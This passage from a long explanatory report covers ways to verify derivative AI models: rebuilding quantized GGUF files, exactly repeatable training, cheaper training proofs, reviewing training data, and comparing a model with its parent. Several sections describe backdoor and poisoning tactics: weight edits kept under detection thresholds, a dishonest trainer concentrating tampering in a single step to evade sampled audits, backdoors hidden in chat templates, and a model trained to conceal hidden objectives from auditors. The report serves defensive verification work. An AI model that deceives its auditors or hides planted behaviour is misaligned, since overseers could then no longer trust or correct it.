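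A project can also make its release archive reproducible from the repository, as curl and PostgreSQL have done. This is easier if the maintainer plans for it. Simon Josefsson, who maintains several widely used libraries, managed it for five of his own releases and described the work in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*. He also tried it with xz 5.8.1, released a year after the attack, but gave up. One of the build tools seemed to come from Arch Linux, but Arch had since moved to a newer version of another tool. Josefsson did not know how to set up an earlier state of Arch and was not certain that the maintainer had used Arch at all.

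Debian developers have started to check more of this path. Until recently, as Reproducible Builds (2025) explains, nothing prevented a Debian developer from uploading an "original" archive that differed from the upstream project's, and users would have blamed any malicious changes on the upstream authors. In December 2025 Lucas Nussbaum announced orig-check, which tries to regenerate the archives that Debian ships and reports differences. He later added Debaudit, which checks whether a source package is faithful before anyone compiles it. Another service, whatsrc.org, started in response to the xz attack and collects source archives from different distributions so that people can compare them. It showed that several distributions had the same source code for version 5.9 of the command-line program zsh, but that this code did not match zsh's repository. The mismatch may well be harmless, since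 archives often contain generated files, but someone has to check what caused it.

### From suspicion to withdrawal

Once Freund suspected liblzma, he could trace the problem to its source because he had all the code and could run it. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. The same day, Debian issued a security advisory and replaced the package with an older version. Fedora and other distributions also withdrew the affected releases within days. Debian's stable edition had never included them because Debian moves packages slowly from unstable to stable, so most servers running Debian were safe. The delay protected them even though nobody had found the problem during that time.

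Investigators could also use the public history to see which files Jia Tan had added and when, which two releases contained the altered build file, and how its commands fitted together. Collin reviewed the code and signed a repaired version, 5.6.2, on 29 May. Specialists took longer to understand the hidden machine code because no source code for it existed, but the distributions could remove it before that analysis was finished.

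## Can anyone rebuild a compressed (quantized) copy of a model and get the same file?

Quantization is the way of changing a model that most resembles compiling a program. A converter reads one file, follows fixed rules and writes another, and it can run on an ordinary computer. Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that anyone can verify trained files, but they make an exception for quantization because they regard it as deterministic.

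Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on two computers, using two builds of the converter on each, and ran each of the 16 combinations ten times. Each combination produced the same hash every time. But with default settings, the two computers produced different files in three of the four formats. The parent model's signature doesn't cover a converted copy, so a user who wants to check the conversion has to know which settings to repeat.

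### What goes into a quantized file

Most GGUF files come from llama.cpp, an open-source program that converts and runs models. In its common formats, the converter chooses a scale for each small block of weights by trying several and keeping the one with the smallest rounding error.

Suppose a block held only three weights: 0.103, −0.048 and 0.071. A scale of 0.020 gives the codes 5, −2 and 4, which the software reads back as 0.100, −0.040 and 0.080. The squared errors add up to 0.000154. A scale of 0.024 gives the codes 4, −2 and 3, and the squared errors add up to 0.000050, so the converter would choose 0.024.

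The converter can also use a calibration file, called an importance matrix, which somebody makes by running the model over a sample text and collecting statistics on which weights matter most. If the first weight in the example counted ten times as much as the others, the totals would become 0.000235 for the scale of 0.020 and 0.000491 for 0.024, so the converter would choose 0.020 and write different codes.

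A person who wants to rebuild a quantized file therefore needs more than the parent's weights:

| Input | What it determines | Where a rebuilder can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent weights, usually at 16 bits | The numbers to be rounded | The publisher's 16-bit file, if there is one, or the parent's own page |
| Recipe | The number format of each part of the model | The finished file, since a label such as Q4_K_M gives only a rough idea |
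| Calibration file | Which rounding errors count most | The publisher, if the publisher has uploaded it |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | How the software prepares text for the model | The finished file |
| Build environment | Small details of the arithmetic | Usually nowhere, apart from the llama.cpp release |

The metadata can matter as much as the weights. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested two copies of a coding model. Both copies lacked a chat template, the text pattern that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and they solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the correct template, the same files solved 98 and 101.

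### The audit of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each, preferring the Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only its header, the first few megabytes, which describe the file's contents. They checked whether an outsider could get the source weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the converter's version and the build environment.

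None of the 198 passed, because none recorded the build environment in its header. The GGUF format has no standard field for it, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, and 18 of these came from two publishers who use a standard template. No card gave the compiler, the processor type or the compiler setting that turned out to matter most. Sixty cards mentioned platforms such as Apple's chips, but only to explain how to run the model.

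The sources were much easier to get, with the full-precision weights and any calibration file public for 148 of the 198 repositories (75%). This count is generous because it accepts the declared parent's weights even when the quantized model is a fine-tune of that parent. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file, the count falls to 111.

The score of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, and is not evidence that anyone tampered with the files or that nobody can rebuild them. Liu and Tsai rebuilt at least three of the sampled files bit for bit, using public information and guessing the environment. For some of the others, the environment may not matter. The formats of 154 files require a search for the best scale, which can give different results on different machines. The other 44 files include simpler 8-bit formats, which often give the same result on any machine.

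Patodiya's results support the same conclusion. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has its own library of quantized models, also without published build records. Patodiya rebuilt nine of these files from the original weights, and the quantized weights matched in all nine. One needed an older recipe, because llama.cpp now stores 32 parts of that model at higher precision. None of the nine used a calibration file, which made them easier to rebuild than many of the files in the audit.

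### Rebuilding one file

An uploader called bartowski publishes quantized copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Bartowski discloses more than most, including the llama.cpp release, a full-precision file and the calibration file. Liu and Tsai used these to rebuild the Q4_K_M copy on a computer with an arm64 processor, the type in recent Macs. They then compared each of the model's 335 tensors, or tables of weights, with the same tensor in bartowski's file.

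| Tensors that match the published file, out of 335 | Compiler's default setting | With floating-point contraction switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the model card, with llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M recipe | 140 | 260 |
| The same, with the publisher's actual recipe | 193 | 335 |

The standard recipe gave 75 tensors the wrong format. The compiler setting affected 142 tensors, including 22 of those 75. Someone who corrected only one of these problems would still not have matched the published file, and would not have known whether to suspect the publisher.

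Bartowski's recipe departed from the standard one by leaving some tensors at full precision and giving others more bits. There are good reasons to do this. Unsloth, a company that also publishes quantized models, concluded from its tests of larger Qwen3.5 models that quantizing certain tensors "is not a good idea". But the file was still labelled Q4_K_M. Bartowski offered the 0.8B model in 23 formats, and the label alone was not enough to reproduce any of them. With the recipes taken from the finished files, copies of all 23 rebuilt on an ordinary PC matched the originals.

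The larger trial covered eight files from four Qwen models. With the recipe and the compiler setting, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven on a PC and five on the arm64 machine. Two of the arm64 failures were almost trivial. In blocks where every weight was zero, the two types of processor wrote different codes that both read back as zero.

The remaining failure, Qwen2.5-7B at Q4_K_M, was more serious. The file came from an older llama.cpp release, which was optimized for whatever processor it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. In a separate trial with a smaller model from that release, four honest rebuilds gave three different results, and none matched the published file.

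This tuning had already caused trouble for llama.cpp's packagers. While working on reproducible builds for the openSUSE distribution, bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, proposed a way to switch it off, and llama.cpp's lead developer accepted the change. Debian also tests the program, and Reinholdtsen (2026), in *Bug#1113813*, referred another developer to a test report about one of the program's manual pages. These efforts matter to model users because a tampered copy of llama.cpp, like Thompson's compiler, could deceive everyone who rebuilt a model with it.

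Some publishers use a different converter. *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF* is a collection of copies made with ik_llama.cpp, a fork of llama.cpp, so anyone rebuilding them would have to use the fork too.

### Floating-point contraction

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so they round after each calculation. Many programs multiply two numbers and add a third. A processor can do this in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step, rounding only at the end. Contraction means that the compiler replaces the two steps with the single one.

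A computer that keeps three significant digits can calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 in two ways. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting 5.60, it gets 0.01. If it does the whole calculation in a single step and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. The single step is usually more accurate, but a compiler may use it in one place and not in another. According to *-ffp-contract=fast* (2021), a blog post about the GCC compiler, an unrelated change elsewhere in a program can alter the result.

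In llama.cpp this happens inside the search for the best scale. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can make the converter choose the other one, which changes the scale it writes and often the codes too. The standard PC build of recent releases doesn't use contraction, while the arm64 build does. This is why the two machines produced different results, and why switching contraction off made their results match in all four formats.

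The developers of a speech codec had the same problem. After version 14 of Apple's compiler began to use contraction by default, reorganising the code was enough to change the codec's output, according to *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"* from 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile phones. ("BE" stands for bit-exact.) The developers proposed the same remedy, which Arm's *Precision and floating-point instruction considerations* also lists among the ways to get consistent results on Arm and PC processors.

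Switching contraction off barely reduces quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on two versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model. It was 10.744 with the default setting and 10.750 with contraction off. That 0.06% increase is about the size of the statistical error, so there may be no real loss. By comparison, rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by about 4% to 5% in the two models for which Patodiya measured it. Liu and Tsai tested only one model and one format, though, and llama.cpp's users run hundreds.

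In July 2026, a developer proposed making this the standard setting for llama.cpp's quantization code, but the proposal was still open in September. The same developer maintains ggufpacker, a tool that pins the inputs to a quantized file, repeats the conversion on different machines and publishes attestations that the results match. So the method already works for new files if publishers use the setting.

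### The calibration file

Bartowski had also published the text used to make the calibration file for Qwen3.5-0.8B, so Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate the file from that text, with the same weights and the same llama.cpp release. The new file had the right structure, with 186 entries that covered the same number of tokens, but no entry had exactly the same values as the original.

The typical difference was about 0.0055% and was similar on a PC and on the arm64 machine. Switching contraction off did not help. The hardware that produced bartowski's version is unknown, and it may have been a graphics chip, which Liu and Tsai did not test.

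These tiny differences were enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors when Liu and Tsai quantized it with their regenerated calibration file and kept everything else the same. A rebuilder therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file and a hash to verify it. However, a dishonest publisher could choose calibration data that damages the model, and anyone who repeated the conversion with the same file would get the same damaged model.

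The publisher's 16-bit file is easier to check. Liu and Tsai converted the original developer's weights to a 16-bit GGUF file and got exactly the file that bartowski had published. They did this for only one repository, but the match suggests that outsiders could sometimes check the whole path from the developer's weights to the 4-bit copy.

### Can statistics replace an exact match?

When a rebuild doesn't match, a verifier could still check whether the differences look innocent by counting the weights that moved more than a certain amount. Contraction changed about 0.22% of the weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model, usually by very little. A cheating converter that changes a 4-bit code by one step typically moves the weight about twenty times as far.

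Liu and Tsai tried this on models they had tampered with at random. When the verifier knew which two environments had produced the files, the test could detect changes to as few as 0.02% of the weights in a tensor. A verifier who doesn't know the environment has to tolerate larger differences, so up to about 0.2% of the weights, or roughly two million in this model, can change undetected.

A careful attacker needs to change far fewer numbers. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers for one word in the model's vocabulary, which raised its score as a possible next word. Every change was below the test's threshold. Afterwards, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. It required access only to the finished weights. An exact rebuild would have exposed the attack, which none of the statistical tests they tried would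 have detected.

Checking a random sample of the file is not a good substitute either. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and a verifier rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This chance is at most km/N. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million of the 256-weight blocks that llama.cpp uses. If 100 of them were altered, the verifier would have to rebuild about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. The verifier would also have to download the 14 GB parent model to check that the inputs were genuine, so it would be simpler to rebuild the whole file.

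### Files that match but don't work

Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's library and found seven that solved at most six of the 164 programming tasks. They ran at normal speed, but the text they produced was often nonsense. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven and every tensor matched, so the files had not been corrupted. Whoever made them had quantized the models to very few bits without a calibration file.

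One was a 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved none of the tasks. Adding a calibration file, with the same weights, converter and formats, raised the score to between 106 and 113. The same uncalibrated recipe worked on the smaller 1.5-billion-weight model, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the recipe alone. Patodiya's 15-task test, which takes about half a minute per file, flagged all seven.

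An exact rebuild also doesn't show whether the parent model is safe, because a faithful conversion of bad weights produces a bad model that passes the check. The metadata needs checking too, because attackers can hide a backdoor in the chat template stored there without touching any weights. Liu and Tsai left metadata out of their comparisons because llama.cpp can write folder names from the converter's computer into it, and Patodiya also compared only the tensors. A complete check would have to remove the folder names and compare everything else.

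### What publishers would have to disclose

Quantization changes the weights themselves, so deleting dates and folder names, as Debian's developers did, won't be enough to produce identical files. Publishers can use settings that give the same result on every machine or record the environment they used, as Debian does in its .buildinfo files.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of the inputs: hashes of the parent weights and calibration file, the recipe, the metadata and the build environment. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log, so most users would not have to repeat it themselves. If floating-point contraction is turned off, the environment record could be as short as the llama.cpp release, the processor type and one compiler setting.

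Some publishers already come close to this. IBM names the llama.cpp release for its Granite 4.2 models and keeps the automated jobs that build its GGUF files in a public repository. Small software projects often document their builds better. *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* describes a tool by the developer spicyneuron that reuses the recipe of an existing GGUF file, and the tool's PyPI release includes a provenance attestation. By contrast, none of the 198 model files in the audit included a record of its build environment.

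The repair should take less work than Debian's, which required thousands of separate bug fixes. Most GGUF files come from one program, llama.cpp, so a new default there and a few extra fields in the file format would cover most new copies. Publishers would still have to upload their calibration files. Older copies are harder to rebuild because their publishers may no longer know which compiler and machine they used. According to ggufpacker's developer, most files made in the common formats before the fix can be rebuilt only with an added file of corrections, and the tool can't attest to them.

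## Can anyone rerun a model's training and get the same weights?

Two training runs of the same recipe normally end with different weights, even if nobody has tampered with either run. Training changes the weights thousands or millions of times, so tiny rounding differences build up, whereas quantization rounds the weights only once.

Training can be set up so that a rerun gives the same weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model whose pretraining anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text. The team works for Gensyn, a company that develops software for verifying AI computations. Gensyn had to plan for exact repetition before the run began, and ensuring it made training five to seven times slower.

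### Why two runs drift apart

In each training step, the program reads a batch of text and calculates how to adjust every weight so that the model would predict that text better. These adjustments are called the gradient. Large runs split the batch among many GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI computing, and add up their gradients before changing the weights.

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down. If it adds another 0.4, it still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip, while an ordinary processor may add the numbers from one end to the other. Gensyn's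 software adds them in the same order on every machine.

Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several other differences:

- Some machines round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice, as in quantization. Gensyn's software always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors normally keep them. The software makes every machine discard them.
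- A model starts with random weights, and different chips generate different random numbers from the same seed (starting number). The software calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so all chips agree.
- Training programs usually hand out the text in a different order if the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn fixed one sequence of text for the whole run, whatever machines process it.
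- When GPUs combine their gradients, NVIDIA's standard software chooses an order that depends on the size and layout of the cluster. Gensyn replaced it with a fixed order.

PyTorch, a common program for training models, has settings that make a run repeatable on one machine. But Hatta (2026) notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that PyTorch's developers do not generally guarantee identical results across different GPUs or software versions.

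### Is an exact check ruled out?

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus concluded from this divergence that comparing outputs is "ruled out" as a check on training. They propose instead that the training system, or special hardware inside it, attest that the trainer followed a declared procedure. Users would have to trust whoever signs the attestation, as npm's users trusted TanStack's build job.

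Training can be set up so that rerunning it gives the same weights. Cesarano and Monperrus correctly described how people usually train models, but they were wrong to treat it as a limit on what is possible. Hatta cites a 2022 study in which Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one by recording the random numbers and patching the software. OPEN-1B's training steps also come out the same on different makes of chip. Cesarano and Monperrus's argument still holds for nearly all published models, because a trainer who did not control the order of the sums can't do so afterwards.

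### How Gensyn made OPEN-1B repeatable

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 80,957 steps. This took 48 GPUs 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were active training. At every step, the training program hashed the data, the weights and the rest of its state. Gensyn published the training text and code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

An auditor can then repeat a step on a single machine:

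1. The auditor loads a published checkpoint. Reaching a particular step may mean replaying the ones between it and the checkpoint.
2. The audit program works out which text the cluster used in that step.
3. It does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and adds up the gradients in the order the cluster used.
4. It updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with Gensyn's.

Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. Each time, Gensyn restarted from an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and used the hashes to check that it got the same results. This was a useful test of the method, but Gensyn was checking its own run.

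Gensyn's reproducible software was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one eight-GPU machine and 5.2 times slower on six such machines. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, roughly a fifth of the running time on six machines. These speeds depended on doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers; with the usual 16-bit numbers, the software was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine.

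The cost also lowered the model's quality, because Gensyn could afford only a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with OLMo's 31.9. A company training a much larger model for sale would find a fivefold slowdown hard to accept.

OPEN-1B is also only a base model, which continues a text but has not learned to follow instructions. The audit does not cover post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, so an exact repeat may have to regenerate those answers too. Hatta reports that this is possible. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical answers from an eight-billion-weight model in 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 60%. The developers of SGLang, a program for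 running models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

Auditors also depend on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible arithmetic, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. Gensyn introduced it in *Verde* (2025), a proposal for settling disputes between computing companies that get different results from the same job. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain that RepOps is also part of REE, a Gensyn product for running models. Gensyn's documentation warns that REE downloads proprietary components from the company's servers. If the audit program works the same way, auditors may be unable to read the code that does their arithmetic, and everyone could get the same wrong answer, as with Thompson's compiler. An outsider could remove this doubt by writing a separate library that follows the same rules and produces the same hashes.

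### How many steps would auditors have to check?

Donaghy and colleagues expect many independent auditors to check a few steps each. If Gensyn had secretly altered the weights in one step, every later step would replay correctly from the altered weights, so auditors would find the problem only by checking that step.

As with sampling the blocks of a quantized file, random checks can easily miss a small change. For a 95% chance of finding one altered step, auditors would have to check about 76,900 of the 80,957 steps, chosen at random. If Gensyn had altered 100 steps, about 2,400 checks would be enough. (These are calculations from the length of the run; Donaghy and colleagues do not give them.)

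At the speed Gensyn measured on one machine, a GPU of the same type would need about 15 minutes for a typical step. The 2,400 checks would take one such GPU about 25 days if auditors check whole stretches, so that they don't have to replay extra steps to reach isolated ones. The 76,900 checks would take more than two years. Volunteers could divide either job, but they would need a public list of who had checked what. If they chose steps at random without coordinating, they would often repeat each other's work, and finding a single altered step would take about 242,500 checks.

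A dishonest trainer would therefore do best to alter only one step. The trainer could even replace all the weights in that step, but anyone who compares neighbouring checkpoints should notice such a large change.

### Cheaper checks

Researchers have also tried to verify training without repeating it exactly. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and a log of the data. A verifier repeats some stretches of the run and accepts results that are close enough. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), other researchers later found ways to forge a passing log with less computation than honest training takes.

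Another method, proof-of-training-data, lets a verifier test whether the trainer used the declared text at the declared time. It relies on a model briefly doing unusually well on text it has just seen. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that the trainer could still have added undeclared text, which is what somebody planting a backdoor would do.

SciCheck adds a statistical test to proof-of-learning. The verifier trains a separate model by the declared recipe and checks whether the records of the submitted run look similar. The verifier also repeats ten random stretches of 50 steps. Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small network with at most 500,000 weights. It caught every run in which the trainer had corrupted the gradients or the training data throughout. When the trainer had skipped the last tenth of the run and invented the records, SciCheck accepted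 31% to 47% of runs, depending on the kind of network.

The statistical test could not distinguish invented records from real ones, so detection relied mainly on the repeated stretches of training. If a trainer tampers with a single stretch, perhaps to plant a backdoor, the chance of catching it is only 1.5% to 12%. SciCheck also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, because it includes the verifier's own training run.

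Training Witnesses leaves most of the work to the trainer. After every step, a program on the trainer's machine multiplies each table of weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller table, then hashes the result. It adds this hash to a record, along with hashes of the data, and links the entries so that nobody can change one without breaking the links. It also repeats about 1% of the steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. In tests with up to two billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower. The trainer can keep the data private and still let outsiders check whether it included a particular text, such as benchmark questions.

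Liu and Sharma report that the method almost always detected tampering on a scale that could plant a backdoor, but in these tests they spread the altered text evenly over the run. If 1% of steps are checked, a trainer who alters 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one who alters a single step has a 99% chance. An attacker might therefore put all the harmful text into a few steps, although it may work less well when concentrated.

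The record is also only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program's code so that the trainer can't easily read or imitate it, but the program runs on a machine that the trainer controls. A cryptographic proof could in theory replace the program, but they chose the scrambled program because it is faster.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What could go wrong |
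|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion weights | Training takes 5 to 7 times as long | Nobody checks the altered step, or the arithmetic library is faulty |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | About 2 billion weights | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long | The trainer alters only a few steps, or breaks the scrambled program |
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 weights | Verification costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining | The trainer fakes a small part of the run |

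### Repeating only a fine-tune

Most people who make derivative models do far less training than this, so an outsider could often repeat all of it. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a model on 10,000 medical documents of 1,000 tokens each, three times over. That is 30 million tokens, about as many as in six of OPEN-1B's steps. At Gensyn's speed, one GPU would need roughly an hour and a half for a model of OPEN-1B's size, and perhaps ten hours for one with seven billion weights. These estimates use pretraining speeds, since neither Gensyn nor Liu and Sharma tested a fine-tune.

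The verifier would check the hash of the parent model, repeat the fine-tune and compare the hash of the result. Because the verifier would repeat every step instead of a sample, they would detect even a single altered step. The same method would work for an adapter, with a much smaller file to compare. For distillation, the hobbyist could publish the teacher's answers as part of the training data, so the verifier would not have to run the teacher.

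The hobbyist might not need Gensyn's software either. If the verifier rents the same type of GPU and installs the same software versions, PyTorch's own settings may be enough to reproduce the weights exactly. The hobbyist would have to record these details, much as Debian does in its .buildinfo files, along with the seed, training settings and document order.

A match would show that the hobbyist trained the declared parent on the declared documents and did nothing else to it. The parent could still have a backdoor, and the fine-tune might not remove it. The bigger practical obstacle is that a hobbyist may have no right to publish the training data, such as medical records or copyrighted textbooks. Training Witnesses could help, since it lets the trainer keep the data private and should work for any kind of training step.

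### Can people review training data like source code?

If outsiders can repeat the training, the data takes the place of source code, and somebody has to decide whether the data is safe. Donaghy and colleagues write that an auditor of OPEN-1B can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". This is too strong, because an auditor can know what is in the data without knowing how it will affect the model.

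OPEN-1B's data contains 332 million documents. Reading one every minute for 2,000 hours a year would take a person almost 2,800 years. Gensyn combined four public collections without reading all the documents, relied on the collections' creators to remove bad material, and added three simple filters, one of which dropped empty documents.

Reviewers can use programs to search for suspicious text, but they have to know what to look for. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that a small number of documents can create a backdoor in a model, and that this number hardly grows with the size of the model or its training data. An attacker therefore has to control a smaller share of a larger training set.

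Harmful code can also hide among millions of lines, as the xz backdoor did, but a programmer who finds it can usually work out what it does. The effect of a training document depends on the rest of the data and on how the model is trained, so a reviewer may read a harmful document without recognising it.

Cloud and colleagues described an example of this in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They found that a model can pick up a trait from text written by another model, even if the text seems unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. The effect seems to depend on both models having the same or a very similar parent, which is common when people train derivatives on each other's outputs. A reviewer could read every document in a small fine-tuning set and still miss the trait, so they would also need to know which model wrote the set.

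Published training data is more useful once somebody suspects a problem. A person who discovers the phrase that triggers a backdoor can search the data for it and trace the documents to the collection they came from, as investigators traced the files that Jia Tan had added to xz. The risk of being traced may also deter a trainer from putting harmful documents into published data.

### Reproducibility as a new copyleft

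People in the open-source movement disagree about whether a model can be open if its training data is not. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It does not require the data itself, because many developers cannot legally redistribute theirs.

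The Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free-software projects, objected that a description of the data is no substitute for the data. Some Debian community members thought most models meeting the definition would not qualify for Debian. Training on equivalent data also can't produce identical weights, so outsiders could not retrain a model on it to check the hash.

Hatta wants to go further and make reproducibility the new copyleft. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, let anyone change and share a program if they pass on the source code under the same terms. Hatta argues that this protects users only if the source code produces the program they run. Model weights have no source code that produces them in this way.

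AI tools have also made copyleft easier to avoid. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, announced that he had used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days. He released the new version under a licence without copyleft, and the original author objected. Hatta concludes that copyleft's obligation should apply to how a system is made, which is harder to copy than its code. Publishers would have to list every input, including the exact data, make training repeatable, and record the software and hardware. Independent groups would rebuild models and publish the hashes.

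Hatta accepts that nobody can reasonably demand a full rerun of training for a model with a trillion weights, and proposes starting with small models and letting verifiers rerun only samples of larger training runs. Sampling would expose widespread tampering but would probably miss a single altered step. The proposal suits fine-tunes better, because verifiers could rerun them in full.

It is less clear who would enforce the obligation. Copyleft works because copyright holders can sue people who break the licence. Hatta suggests that advanced AI systems used in areas such as government procurement, defence and medicine should have to meet the main requirements. Debian can enforce reproducibility more simply, because its release team can keep a package out.

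## Can the difference between a model and its parent be read?

Rerunning a fine-tune can confirm that a publisher did what they declared, but few publishers provide enough information to rerun it. An outsider who has only the derivative and its parent can still compare the two, as programmers compare two versions of a program, which researchers call model diffing. These methods often reveal what a fine-tune taught a model, provided the training was narrow and the trainer didn't try to hide it. Nobody has yet shown that they can rule out harmful changes.

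### A source diff and a weight diff

Programmers review a change by reading a diff, which lists the lines removed from a file and the lines added. The diff of Debian's 2006 OpenSSL change, for example, showed that the packager had removed one instruction in two places.

The diff is complete, so a reviewer knows that the rest of the file stayed the same. It is also local, so the reviewer knows which two functions to study. The code is in C, which many programmers can read. A reviewer can still miss a problem in a readable diff, as the xz attack showed, but an expert with enough time can establish what each line does.

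Comparing two sets of weights is even easier. Suppose that a small table in a model contains four weights, and fine-tuning changes them slightly:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Difference | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The difference in the last row is as complete as any source diff, because adding it to the parent gives the fine-tuned model. An ordinary computer can do the same subtraction for seven billion weights. But fine-tuning can change all of them, so the difference isn't confined to one part of the model, and a reader can't interpret any single number in it.

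A LoRA adapter stores this kind of difference in a shorter form. Each of the four differences in the table is a number from the column (2, −1) times a number from the row (0.01, −0.02). For example, the top right difference is 2 × −0.02 = −0.04. The adapter stores the column and the row instead of the products. This saves no space for four weights, but a table of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 16.8 million weights, and an adapter with eight such pairs can change it with only 65,536 numbers.

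The pair also describes exactly what the change does. The model scores how closely the table's input matches the row, multiplies the column by that score, and adds the result to the table's output. To interpret the change, a reader would have to know what kind of text produces an input like the row and what the later parts of the model do with the column. An adapter is therefore a small, complete diff, but it consists of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them.

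Researchers have tried to put the difference between a model and its parent into words. They usually test a method by fine-tuning a model to have a known habit or belief and checking whether the method finds it. The methods use evidence ranging from the models' answers to their weights.

### Comparing answers

The simplest approach is to ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to each pair of models. Another language model described how the two answers to each prompt differed. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarised each group as a claim about one of the models. Finally, a language model acting as a judge tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

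They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. The method looks for features that appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

Both methods detected harmful advice from a seven-billion-weight Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The judge confirmed this claim every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. The comparison by a language model also showed that fine-tuning had shortened the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

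Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The methods detected only that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated its assumption in response to these prompts, few of which gave it any reason to. Both methods work by comparing answers, so they could not have detected the assumption.

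This limitation is serious for backdoors, because a thousand ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. The approach is more useful for checking what changed between two releases of a commercial model, because it doesn't need the weights. Kempf and colleagues found that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, a change Google hadn't documented.

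### Comparing scores for the next word

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Fine-tuning can raise a word's score without raising it enough for the model to use the word. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may score "cake" slightly higher than its parent does, even in a text about football.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use this to find out what a model has learned:

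1. Both models read the same 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, the program subtracts the parent's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score.
3. It notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. It counts how often each token appears in these lists and ranks the tokens by that count.

They tried it on a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Researchers had trained the model to believe, falsely, that the programs that score AI answers during training give higher scores for odd reasons, such as a recipe containing chocolate, and then trained it to conceal these beliefs. In an earlier contest based on such a model, at least one team of human auditors failed to find the hidden objective, even after tens of hours of work.

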